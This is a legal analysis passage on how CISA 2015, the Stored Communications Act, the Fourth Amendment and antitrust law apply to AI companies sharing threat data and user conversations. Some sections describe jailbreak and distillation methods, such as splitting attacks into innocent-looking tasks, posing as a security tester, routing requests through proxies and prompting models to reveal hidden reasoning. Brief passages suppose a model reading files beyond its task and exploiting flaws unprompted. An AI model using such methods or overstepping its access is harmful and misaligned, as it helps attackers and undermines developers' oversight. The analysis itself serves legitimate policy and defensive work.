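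**Biological weapons.** Suppose a user repeatedly asks for help growing a dangerous bacterium. The request travels through an information system but does not threaten one. The Act lets agencies use an indicator to respond to a specific threat involving a weapon of mass destruction, so it seems odd that a company's clearest evidence of such a threat may not be an indicator. The company would have to rely on other laws to report the user. If the same user had also stolen a password to reach a laboratory's computers, the data about the theft would qualify.

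**Capability tests.** AI companies test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks or help with weapons. A result such as "the model completed seven of ten simulated intrusions" probably isn't a cyber threat indicator, because it describes no attack and no flaw in anyone's system. A court would probably read "vulnerability" in something close to its ordinary sense, a weakness, even though the definition covers any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control, and skill at hacking is arguably an attribute of a model. Read that literally, the definition would make every feature of every hacking tool a vulnerability. If the model found a real flaw in a commercial firewall during the test, the company can share that flaw.

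**Vulnerabilities found by AI.** A flaw in widely used software is equally exploitable whether a model or a person finds it. But a model may also report a flaw that does not exist, and such a flaw cannot help anyone defeat a security control. It is uncertain whether the Act protects honest mistakes, and a company that forwards a model's findings without checking them is more exposed to that uncertainty.

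**Attacks with no human attacker.** An intrusion can also happen without a person directing it, as in OpenAI's July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Section 650 defines a threat as an "action" and an incident as an "occurrence" that endangers a system without lawful authority. Neither word requires a human attacker. A plaintiff might object that the word "effort" implies somebody trying to do harm, but computer worms also spread without a person directing them, and it would be strange if the Act did not cover worms. The flaws that the AI model exploited in the OpenAI incident would qualify as cyber threat indicators in any case.

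It is less clear whether data counts as a cyber threat indicator when it shows a model misusing access that its developer gave it, such as by reading files outside its assigned task. The developer could compare the model to the engineer with a valid login. The comparison works if the developer can show which files the model had permission to use.

### Government guidance on AI data

The fullest official statement on AI data is the CISA agency's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025). It explains how AI developers, providers and users can share information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's partnership with industry and other governments. It mostly restates the legal test, under which CISA 2015 covers AI-related information "to the extent the information qualifies" as an indicator or defensive measure. It does not classify particular kinds of AI data.

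The agency's playbook excludes AI safety (risks to human life, health, property or the environment), as well as fairness and ethics. This exclusion is only weak support for the view that requests for help with biological weapons are not indicators, because the agency was setting the scope of its own document, not interpreting the Act. Some events involve both safety and security. If an intruder alters a hospital's diagnostic model so that it misses tumors, the attack endangers patients, but the hospital can still share data about it under the Act because it also harms the integrity of an information system.

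The playbook's checklist covers more information than the Act clearly protects. It includes the model's name, version and architecture, what the company knows about the training dataset, any outside systems the model could access, the adversarial prompt, and the part of the response that shows the attack worked. A prompt that exposed customers' records would qualify as a cyber threat indicator. The model's architecture would qualify only if others needed it to understand the flaw, and a developer may consider it a valuable secret. CISA wrote that it welcomes information even when a company cannot fill in every item, so a developer can leave the architecture out.

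The guidance from DHS and DOJ is less helpful. The April 2024 version gives nine examples of indicators that a company may share, and none involves an AI system. In the closest example, an engineering company describes the types of files that intruders took. An AI company reporting the theft of model weights is in much the same position, but none of the examples resembles a jailbreak or a distillation campaign.

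### Is distillation a cybersecurity threat?

Developers routinely distill their own large models to make cheaper ones, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that companies and open-source groups also distill other developers' systems in legitimate work. Just Security called the distillation campaigns disclosed in February 2026 adversarial because they relied on fraudulent accounts and deliberately got around defenses. In an April memo, the White House accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to "extract capabilities from American AI models", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo described tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

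*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on September 8, 2026, is the most detailed official account. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread their requests across the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, and resellers that strip out information about the user. They also allegedly used "transfer stations", a gray market of proxies that disguise where a request comes from. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

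Developers would want to share the signs of such a campaign. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists several from the advisory: groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands or millions of queries on a single topic. MiniMax reportedly redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

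#### Theft of information or breach of contract?

A developer would argue that these campaigns attack confidentiality. It keeps its weights secret because they contain abilities that cost a great deal to produce. One answer reveals very little about the weights, but millions of well-chosen answers let a competitor reproduce some of those abilities without access to them. The developer permitted customers to ask questions, but not to try to copy the model, just as it did not permit its engineer to take the files. Security writers already use this language. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) also calls the practice "model extraction attacks". The label does not settle what the statute means, but it shows that the developer's reading is not eccentric.

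The opposing argument is that the answers were the product, and the developer chose to send them in exchange for payment. The customer took nothing the developer had withheld. The weights stayed on the developer's servers, the model kept working, and other customers noticed nothing. The developer lost a lead over a competitor, for which it can sue for breach of contract or perhaps under trade secret law.

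The Act's legislative history somewhat supports this side. DHS and DOJ cite the Senate committee's report for the point that authorized activities, such as heavy use of bandwidth, are not threats even if they incidentally cause harm. A paying customer who sends a million queries looks rather similar. The committee also described indicators as the techniques and malware that attackers use to compromise their victims' networks, and a distiller need not compromise any network. The developer can reply that copying the model's abilities is the distiller's purpose, not an incidental effect. The bandwidth example also assumes that the activity was authorized.

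#### False accounts, regional blocks and business terms

False accounts make that assumption doubtful. If a developer refuses to serve companies in China and a Chinese company opens accounts under invented names, the developer never agreed to serve that company. But the developer did issue the accounts and answer the questions, and the rule against false names is itself a term of service. Even a campaign that breaks ten such terms arguably involves only terms-of-service violations.

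A court might look to the main federal hacking statute, which also depends on authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. That helps the distiller who has a valid account. However, the Court left open whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can limit access. CISA 2015 also has a different purpose, and Congress may have wanted "unauthorized" to cover more conduct in a law that encourages warnings than in one that sends people to prison.

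Evading a regional block is better evidence than a false name because the user has used a proxy to get around a technical barrier set up by the developer. The same is true of a customer who comes back after a ban. NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks one. It is difficult for someone using such a system to claim they thought they had permission.

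Whether the terms are business or consumer matters only to the exclusion. If the distiller used a commercial interface, it did not break a *consumer* term, so on its face the exclusion does not apply. The advisory also describes bulk purchases of premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. Those may well come with consumer terms, so one campaign could involve both kinds of contract.

None of this proves harm to confidentiality, because someone can gain access without permission and still see nothing secret. The developer's best answer is that the definition of a threat also lists "security". A method that reliably gets around access controls weakens a system's security, whatever the intruder does once inside. The statutory definition of malicious command and control also helps, since it covers methods of unauthorized remote "use" of a system, which a transfer station arguably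 provides. The developer must still be sharing the data to protect a system from a threat or vulnerability, not just to protect its market position.

#### Hidden reasoning

The case for coverage is strongest when a distiller tries to extract information that the developer withholds. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of it because it can be used to train another model to work through problems. SecureWorld reports that the advisory accuses DeepSeek of prompting models to write out this reasoning step by step.

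According to The Next Web, the prompts tell a model to imagine how it might have reached an earlier answer and describe the steps, so the result may be a new explanation rather than the hidden reasoning. But the restriction on showing the reasoning protects confidential information, and a prompt that gets past it is a method of defeating a security control. The developer can share the prompt on that basis without proving that distillation is a "threat", and so without facing the terms-of-service exclusion.

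| What the developer has found | How strong is the case for coverage? |
|---|---|
| A customer using its real name, in a permitted country, trains a model on the answers in breach of consumer terms | Weak, and the exclusion probably applies |
| The same conduct in breach of business terms | Weak: the exclusion does not apply, but there is little sign of an attack on a system |
| Accounts opened under false names, with no technical barrier evaded | Uncertain |
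| Proxies that get around regional blocks, or new accounts that get around a ban | Fairly strong, at least for data about the evasion |
| Prompts that draw out hidden reasoning | Strong for the prompts, less certain for the rest of the campaign |

#### How much the advisory helps

The advisory's wording supports the developers' side. The agencies say the companies used these routes "to gain unauthorized access" and published the findings as a cybersecurity advisory. They also described the techniques using MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. CISA, which helped write the advisory, also works on the official guidance to the Act, so its view would carry some weight.

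But the same sentence of the advisory also says the companies were "consequently violating U.S. AI companies' terms of use", which is how the other side would describe all of the conduct. The agencies were describing conduct, not applying section 650. They urged model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to share intelligence so that they could see campaigns spread across several services. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not specify what legal protections participants would need.

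That omission matters because developers will sometimes accuse the wrong customer. A large business or a laboratory running benchmarks can also send enormous numbers of queries, and SecureWorld warns that behavioral signals can produce both false positives and false negatives. Suppose a developer tells its competitors that a testing company's accounts look like a distillation campaign, and they all cut the company off. If the company sues and the court decides that the account data was not a cyber threat indicator, section 1505 does not require the court to dismiss the suit.

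Calling the data a defensive measure would not settle whether distillation is legally a threat. A rule that flags new accounts running at full capacity from their first hour could be a defensive measure, but only if it detects or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The word "suspected" helps a developer who is unsure of the facts, but not one who is unsure how the law classifies distillation.

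The agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. A developer could share its method if the method qualifies as a defensive measure, but section 1505 does not protect the developer when it uses the method. A legitimate customer who paid for full-quality answers and received worse ones could still sue.

A cautious developer would therefore start by sharing the addresses of the transfer stations, the methods used to get around its blocks and the prompts that expose hidden reasoning. It would leave out ordinary questions and answers, and record why the recipients need each item to protect their systems. Account clusters are riskier to share, especially if volume is the only suspicious thing about them.

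Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies would share, but that Congress should update them. He seems right on both points. The definitions already cover the theft of model weights, but a developer deciding whether to warn its competitors about a heavy user with a false name has to guess how a judge would apply language that Congress wrote in 2015 with network intrusions in mind.

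## May an AI company give the government its users' conversations and account data?

If the Stored Communications Act covers an AI company's service, the company may voluntarily give the government a user's conversations or account data only under an exception. The main exceptions are for the user's consent, the company's own protection, and danger to someone's life. CISA 2015 can override these limits, but only for data that qualifies as a cyber threat indicator. Most commentators think the Act covers chatbots, but no court appears to have squarely decided the question. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

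### What the Stored Communications Act restricts

Congress passed the Act in 1986, and it is codified at sections 2701 to 2713 of Title 18. It protects the contents of communications more strictly than records about the customer. At an AI company, the contents would be the user's prompts and the model's answers. The records would include the user's name, login times, IP addresses and payment card number.

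The U.S. Code's *§ 2702* limits what a company that serves the public may voluntarily disclose. Unless an exception applies, the company may not knowingly disclose the contents of users' communications to anyone, or customer records to a government agency. It may give customer records to private parties. A developer can therefore give a competitor the name of the person who registered a suspicious account, but it needs an exception to give that name to the FBI.

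Section 2703 governs what an agency can compel.

| Data | Volunteered to a US agency | Volunteered to a private party | Compelled by a US agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Only under an exception | Only under an exception | Usually a warrant |
| Name, login times, payment details | Only under an exception | Allowed | A subpoena is enough |
| Other account records | Only under an exception | Allowed | Usually a court order |

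Whether the government always needs a warrant for the contents of users' messages has long been disputed. Pell and Salgado (2026) note in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that some readings of the Act let agencies obtain messages without a warrant if the user has already opened them or they are more than 180 days old. They want Congress to require a warrant for all contents. Large providers have mostly insisted on a warrant since 2010, when a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment protects stored email.

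A customer can sue a provider that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules. A provider that relied in good faith on a warrant or on permission in a statute has a complete defense.

### Does the Act cover chatbots?

The Act applies to two kinds of business. An "electronic communication service" (ECS) lets users send or receive electronic communications, as an email provider does. A "remote computing service" (RCS) offers the public computer storage or processing over a network. According to Lawfare, Congress defined both broadly, hoping the law would outlast the technology of 1986.

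In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that AI companies fit at least one of these definitions and possibly both. For more than 20 years, courts have treated what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer receives it. Some courts have treated search queries as contents, and a prompt looks much like a search query. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers on a 2026 panel also agreed that many chatbots are probably both kinds of service.

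The government may agree. Pfefferkorn points to a warrant that Homeland Security Investigations obtained for an OpenAI user's data. The agent's affidavit cited section 2703, though she concedes that the agent may have copied the language from a template for email warrants.

The best argument against coverage is that an AI company doesn't carry messages between people. The user writes to the company's own model, which replies. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* notes that the Act does not restrict the government when it seeks records from a party to the communication. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue was neither an ECS nor an RCS, even though customers sent it their details through its website. Pfefferkorn's browser cases do not fully answer this argument, because a message can be an electronic communication without making its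 recipient a communications service.

The RCS definition suits a chatbot better. An AI company sells computer processing itself, while JetBlue used computers to sell flights. The ban on disclosure by an RCS also covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent, and that description fits a model's answer fairly well.

But that ban might not cover some chatbots, because it protects contents only if the provider holds them "solely" to give the customer storage or processing and may not access them to provide any other service. A company that trains new models on its users' conversations arguably uses them for another purpose. In July 2024, a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta, which used their customers' content for their own business purposes. The state's supreme court then agreed to review the case, so the earlier decision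 is an uncertain precedent.

This condition could have the odd result that the Act protects a developer's business traffic but not the conversations in its free chatbot. Suppose a bank sends its customers' questions to a model through a developer's interface for business software, under a contract that forbids the developer to train on them. The developer looks like an RCS, with the bank as its customer, so the Act might protect those questions. If the same developer trains on its free chatbot's conversations, the Act might not protect them. The developer could answer that training and safety checks are part of providing the processing, but it is unclear under the statute whether they are.

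#### What courts have decided

Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision that directly addresses whether a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot is protected. The article predicts that courts will extend the Stored Communications Act to chatbots, partly because a federal court applied it to private messages on Facebook and MySpace in 2010. Its other main example, a lawsuit against Google over search queries, is weaker support because the case settled.

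The December 2026 ruling came in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people. OpenAI asked the court to keep the killer's conversations secret, partly because of the Stored Communications Act. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and allowed only narrow redactions, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

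*Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) takes the ruling as a sign of how little protection users have. But the ruling is narrow on the Act itself. OpenAI had to give compelling reasons for secrecy and failed to show that the Act was one of them. A company with a fuller argument, or a user suing over a disclosure to the police, could still persuade another judge that the Act applies.

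Other recent rulings on chatbot records concerned attorney-client privilege and the protection for legal work, neither of which determines whether a company may volunteer a conversation to the FBI. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with a chatbot, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). A New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

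#### What depends on the answer

If an AI company is an electronic communication service or a remote computing service, it needs an exception to the Stored Communications Act or authorization under CISA 2015 before it voluntarily discloses a conversation to anyone. If it is neither, the Act does not stop it from sending the FBI an entire chat history. Its promises to users, state privacy laws and, for users in Europe, data protection law might still prevent that disclosure.

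Coverage also helps companies resist demands for user data. The Act has no exception for civil lawsuits, so a covered provider can refuse a private litigant's subpoena for a user's conversations. Without coverage, the company could not refuse on that ground, and its users would not be protected by the Act's rules on warrants.

AI companies therefore have mixed incentives. OpenAI argued that the Stored Communications Act covered it when it wanted to keep conversations confidential, but coverage would also limit its freedom to warn the police. Pervaiz (2026), in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*, points out that the ECS and RCS definitions also affect other laws, including section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government require providers to help it monitor foreigners abroad.

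The Act seems more likely than not to cover AI companies, mainly because of its definition of a remote computing service (RCS). A cautious company should assume that it is covered and find an exception before sharing users' data.

### When a company may volunteer data

**Consent.** A provider may disclose contents with the consent of the sender or the intended recipient, or of the subscriber if the service is an RCS. It may disclose account records with the customer's consent. Few attackers would consent if asked, so companies rely on their terms of service for consent.

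In August 2026, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a user's privacy suit, arguing that she had accepted terms and a privacy policy that "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The wording of the terms matters a great deal. A court might accept a clear statement that the company reports suspected hacking to law enforcement. A general statement about sharing data with "partners" is weaker, because courts have held that users who accept one use of their messages have not necessarily accepted another.

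An AI company might also claim that it is the intended recipient of every prompt and can therefore consent to disclosure on its own. A court would probably resist this claim because it would leave the ban on disclosing prompts with almost no effect. One could also reply that the company is a party to the conversation and not a covered provider.

**Protecting the provider.** A company may disclose contents or records when doing so is "necessarily incident" to protecting its own rights or property. It can use this exception when someone tries to steal model weights, pays with a stolen card, or opens a set of accounts under false names to copy a model. The company should send only what the recipient needs to help protect the company.

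The exception applies less clearly when a customer uses a model to attack somebody else. If a user has Claude write code to break into a hospital, the main victim is the hospital. The developer could argue that the user is abusing its service, damaging its reputation and exposing it to lawsuits. This is a reasonable argument for sharing the account's details, which could help keep the attacker off the service. It is a weaker argument for sharing the whole conversation, especially after the developer has closed the account.

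**Emergencies.** A provider may give contents or records to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that someone is at risk of being killed or seriously hurt, and that the emergency is too urgent for the disclosure to wait. Congress removed an earlier requirement that the danger be "immediate", so a company can report a credible plan for an attack next month if waiting for a warrant would be dangerous. If a user asks a model for help growing a dangerous bacterium and names a train station as the target, the conversation is probably not a cyber threat indicator, but the emergency exception fits it well.

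Economic harm and ordinary espionage do not qualify for the exception. It also does not let the company send the conversation to a competitor, even if the same user has an account there.

Another gap is that the emergency exception does not literally cover sending conversations to foreign police, because the Act defines a "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge killer's account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, and did not alert the police. If it had judged the danger serious enough, it could have told the FBI. It could also have given Canadian police the account records, which the Act lets providers disclose to anyone other than a governmental entity, and relied on consent to share the messages or on the FBI to pass them on.

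**Evidence of a crime.** A provider may also give law enforcement the contents of conversations that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern a crime. This exception applies, for example, when a technician comes across a murder plot while fixing a fault. It probably doesn't cover what a team finds by searching conversations for misuse, because that search is deliberate. Separate rules cover reports of child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse.

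These exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it. If an FBI agent calls and describes an emergency, the company can still ask for a warrant.

### How CISA 2015 changes the analysis

Because CISA 2015 applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", a company can share an indicator even if it comes from a conversation that the Stored Communications Act protects. The company must first remove from the indicator any personal information it knows to be irrelevant. The Stored Communications Act still protects the rest of the conversation.

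The definition of an indicator includes a catch-all item, which excludes anything that another law forbids disclosing. An attacker's account name will often fit only that item. If the Stored Communications Act forbids the company to give the name to the FBI, the name is not an indicator and CISA 2015 does not protect the disclosure. But the Stored Communications Act does not forbid giving the name to a competing developer, so on a literal reading the same name could be an indicator when shared with a competitor but not when shared with the government.

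If an exception lets the developer give the FBI the account name to protect its own property, no law forbids the disclosure, and the name can be an indicator. Section 1505 could then protect the developer from lawsuits, provided it shared the name through an approved channel.

If CISA 2015 lapses on December 11, companies will have only the exceptions in section 2702 for new disclosures.

### Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign

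Anthropic's disclosure of November 2025 shows how many kinds of data one case can involve. In mid-September, the company detected a campaign of cyberattacks on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded against a small number of them. They got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling the model that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defenses.

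Anthropic said it investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations where appropriate and coordinated with authorities. It also published a report describing the attackers' methods. It did not name the authorities, list what it gave them or explain its legal basis. The table sorts the data such a company would hold, assuming that the Stored Communications Act covers such companies.

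| Data | Basis for giving it to a US agency | Basis for giving it to another company |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of attack servers, and malicious code | CISA 2015 | CISA 2015 |
| Prompts | CISA 2015 for the parts that describe the attack method; consent or self-protection for the rest | The same |
| Account names | Self-protection or consent; otherwise a subpoena | The Stored Communications Act allows it |
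| Payment details | Self-protection or consent; otherwise a subpoena | The Stored Communications Act allows it, though other privacy laws may not |
| Victims' identities | CISA 2015 if needed to describe the harm; otherwise consent or self-protection | CISA 2015 for warning the victim about the attack on it |

Server addresses are the simplest case because they are standard cyber threat indicators, even when they appear in a prompt and are therefore part of a conversation's contents.

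The prompts need more editing. The false story about a security firm is useful to other developers because it shows how the attackers got the model to help them break into networks. A few sentences may be enough to explain the trick. If a prompt also contains an employee's password from a victim's network, the company should remove the password before sharing the prompt.

Account names and payment details are records, so the Act restricts giving them to an agency but not to a competitor. Self-protection is a good basis for giving them to an agency if the attackers opened accounts under false names or paid with stolen cards. However, a stolen card may belong to an innocent person, and most recipients do not need its number. The company can also give the FBI the server addresses and dates first, then wait for a subpoena for the rest. An agency can require the company to preserve its records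 in the meantime.

Whether an AI company should identify victims depends on why the recipient needs to know who they are. An agency may need to know that a particular chemical manufacturer lost data. Official guidance on CISA 2015 says that the names of a malicious email's targets are usually unrelated to the threat, so the AI company should normally leave out the names of individual employees. When the AI company warns the manufacturer itself, it can describe the attack on the manufacturer's systems without naming the other victims.

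The attackers do not lose the Act's protection by being foreign. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that the wider communications privacy law protects foreign citizens whose messages are stored in the United States. Chinese government hackers are unlikely to sue Anthropic, so the main risk is a lawsuit from a legitimate security tester whom a company mistakes for one of them.

### What developers tell their users

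Developers' policies distinguish between government demands and reports a company makes voluntarily. According to Pfefferkorn, OpenAI's policy is to disclose user content to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. She describes xAI's policy as more ambiguous because it accepts "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant."

OpenAI's policy on demands does not rule out voluntary reports. The company said in August 2025 that if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, it might refer the case to law enforcement. It said it was not then referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) that its automated systems escalate threats to life or serious harm to others "for limited human review".

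Anthropic's 2025 consumer privacy policy gave the company broader discretion, allowing it to disclose user data to assist investigations, protect anyone's health and safety, or enforce its legal rights. Such wording helps a company argue that its users consented, but it gives users little idea of which conversations the company will report.

OpenAI's threshold of an imminent threat is stricter than that of the Stored Communications Act, which does not require the danger to be immediate. After Tumbler Ridge, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Yet in a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the killer's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Act permits a warning but does not require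 one, so the question in such lawsuits is whether negligence law does.

### When does a company become the government's agent?

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If Anthropic reads a user's conversations to enforce its own rules and then reports what it finds, that is not a government search. But if officials direct or encourage the search strongly enough, a court may treat the company as their agent. The search then generally needs a warrant, and a defendant may be able to get the evidence excluded from trial.

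To decide whether a company acted as a government agent, courts consider how far the government took part in the search and why the company searched. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court held that Yahoo and Facebook had not become government agents by looking for child sexual exploitation on their services and reporting it. Both companies had their own business reasons to keep users who exploit children off their services. An AI developer has similar reasons to look for hackers.

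The risk grows once a company and an agency work together. Suppose a developer reports a suspicious account, and the FBI asks it to leave the account open, watch what the user types and search every other customer's prompts for the same target. The developer still wants to protect its service, but it would be searching at the FBI's request, so the FBI should get a warrant. CISA 2015 does not permit federal agencies to require companies to provide information. That makes ordinary sharing look voluntary, but it does not excuse a search that an agency directed.

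Automated monitoring can also raise a warrant problem. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software flagged files that matched known images of child abuse, and an investigator opened them before any Google employee had looked. The appeals court held that he needed a warrant because he learned more from the files than Google had. If an AI company's classifier flags a conversation and nobody at the company reads it, an agent who reads it first could also need a warrant. Human review before a referral therefore protects both the user and any later prosecution.

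These rules matter only if users have a constitutional right to privacy in their chats, which remains an open question. Prosecutors can argue that users gave up their privacy by sharing their chats with a company. According to National Law Review, a federal judge wrote that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, but he was deciding what evidence OpenAI had to produce in a civil case, not what the police could search.

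The Supreme Court has become less willing to accept that argument for sensitive data. In 2026 it ruled that geofence warrants, which make technology companies hand over users' location data, are searches under the Fourth Amendment, according to Law360's *Justices Clarify Geofence Warrant Standards*. Chatbot conversations can reveal at least as much about a person as location data does. This would probably not help the hackers in Anthropic's case, because the Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad when he had no substantial connection to the United States. An American user whom a company reports by mistake would have a much stronger claim.

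## Can competing AI companies share threat data under antitrust law?

Competing AI companies can exchange technical threat data with little antitrust risk, and CISA 2015 expressly exempts much of this sharing. The exemption is less reliable for details of suspect accounts, and it does not cover an agreement to ban a customer. It also does not cover agreements to slow AI development, which caused a political dispute in 2026. A bill in Congress would protect both threat sharing and some slowdown agreements, although the two raise very different antitrust problems.

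### How courts judge exchanges between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

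Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court noted that even exchanging price data does not always harm competition. But shared information can help competitors coordinate. If two AI companies know what the other will charge businesses next quarter, each can raise its prices without fear of being undercut. Knowing the address of a server that spreads malware does not help them coordinate prices.

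How the companies act on the data can create a separate problem. Suppose three developers learn that a customer looks suspicious. If each decides alone whether to close the customer's account, they have no agreement about that customer. If they promise each other to close the accounts, the customer can sue over a group boycott. The customer may also try to prove such a promise from the timing, for example if all three closed the accounts within an hour of a weekly call.

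### What the 2015 exemption covers

Under section 1503(e) of the United States Code, private entities do not violate antitrust law by exchanging an indicator or defensive measure for a cybersecurity purpose. The exemption also covers "assistance relating to the prevention, investigation, or mitigation of a cybersecurity threat". If intruders reached the servers that store one developer's model weights, a competitor could lend engineers to help trace the intruders without violating antitrust law. Section 1505 does not protect such assistance, so the engineers' work could still lead to other kinds of lawsuits.

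The antitrust exemption in CISA 2015 covers only information or assistance that helps deal with a threat to an information system or the data in it. If engineers sharing threat data went on to discuss product launches, the exemption would not cover that discussion. It also depends on the Act's definitions, so it is uncertain whether it covers distillation data. The exemption lapses whenever the rest of the Act does.

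Section 1507(e) of the United States Code provides that nothing in the Act permits the following:

- price-fixing, dividing a market between competitors, monopolizing or attempting to monopolize a market, or boycotting;
- exchanging price or cost information, customer lists, or information about future competitive planning.

Ordinary antitrust law still governs the conduct on this list, and the list makes nothing newly illegal. Price-fixing is illegal per se, but a court would normally weigh an exchange of customer lists under the rule of reason.

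### Is a list of suspect accounts a customer list?

Suppose a developer finds 200 accounts, opened under false names, that seem to be part of one distillation campaign. It wants to send a competitor the account names, email addresses and payment details. A plaintiff could call this data a customer list, because every account belongs to a paying user and the Act makes no exception for users suspected of fraud.

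The developer would answer that Congress grouped customer lists with prices and competitive plans because companies can use all three to divide up a market or win each other's business. A competitor is unlikely to want these 200 customers. The Act also lets companies share personal information that is directly related to a threat, and that permission would mean little if a company lost the antitrust exemption by naming any customer.

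The developer has the better antitrust argument when it shares information about fake accounts. Its argument is weaker if it shares a list of its heaviest business users and their usage, because the competitor's sales team could use the list to find large customers. No court appears to have decided where lawful sharing ends.

A developer can reduce the antitrust risk by converting each email address into a hash before sharing it. The competitor can then hash its own customers' addresses in the same way and look for matches without receiving a readable list of the developer's customers. The developer should also leave out what customers pay, and each company should decide for itself which accounts to close.

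### The 2014 statement and its present status

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* also addresses cyber threat sharing but does not create an exemption. The agencies wrote that they would consider why companies exchange data, what kind of data it is, and whether the exchange is likely to harm competition. They listed the source email addresses of attacks among ordinary threat indicators, which gives some support to sharing the email addresses of suspect accounts.

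Their main precedent was a letter that DOJ sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit serving the energy industry. The institute planned to exchange information on security practices and vulnerabilities, and perhaps later on attacks in progress. DOJ said it did not intend to challenge the plan, which barred discussions of prices, purchasing and future product innovation.

AI developers could copy those rules, but the ban on discussing future products would be awkward for them. A developer that warns competitors about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may also reveal what it is about to sell.

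The 2014 statement relies heavily on general guidelines for collaboration between competitors. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI. But in a footnote to *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*, the agencies wrote that they "stand by" their assessment of cyber threat sharing, so the 2014 statement remains their position.

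The agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidelines on February 23, 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*. They were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market research group, asked the agencies to address AI safety and security. Like the 2014 statement, new guidance would not stop private lawsuits or state-law claims, as Schnabel and Crane of the Law Reform Institute point out in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

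### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the forum to detect distillation that violates their terms of service.

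The companies do not appear to have published a list of what they exchange. CNAS has suggested that it would be useful to share account indicators, the networks that requests come from, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, has testified that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

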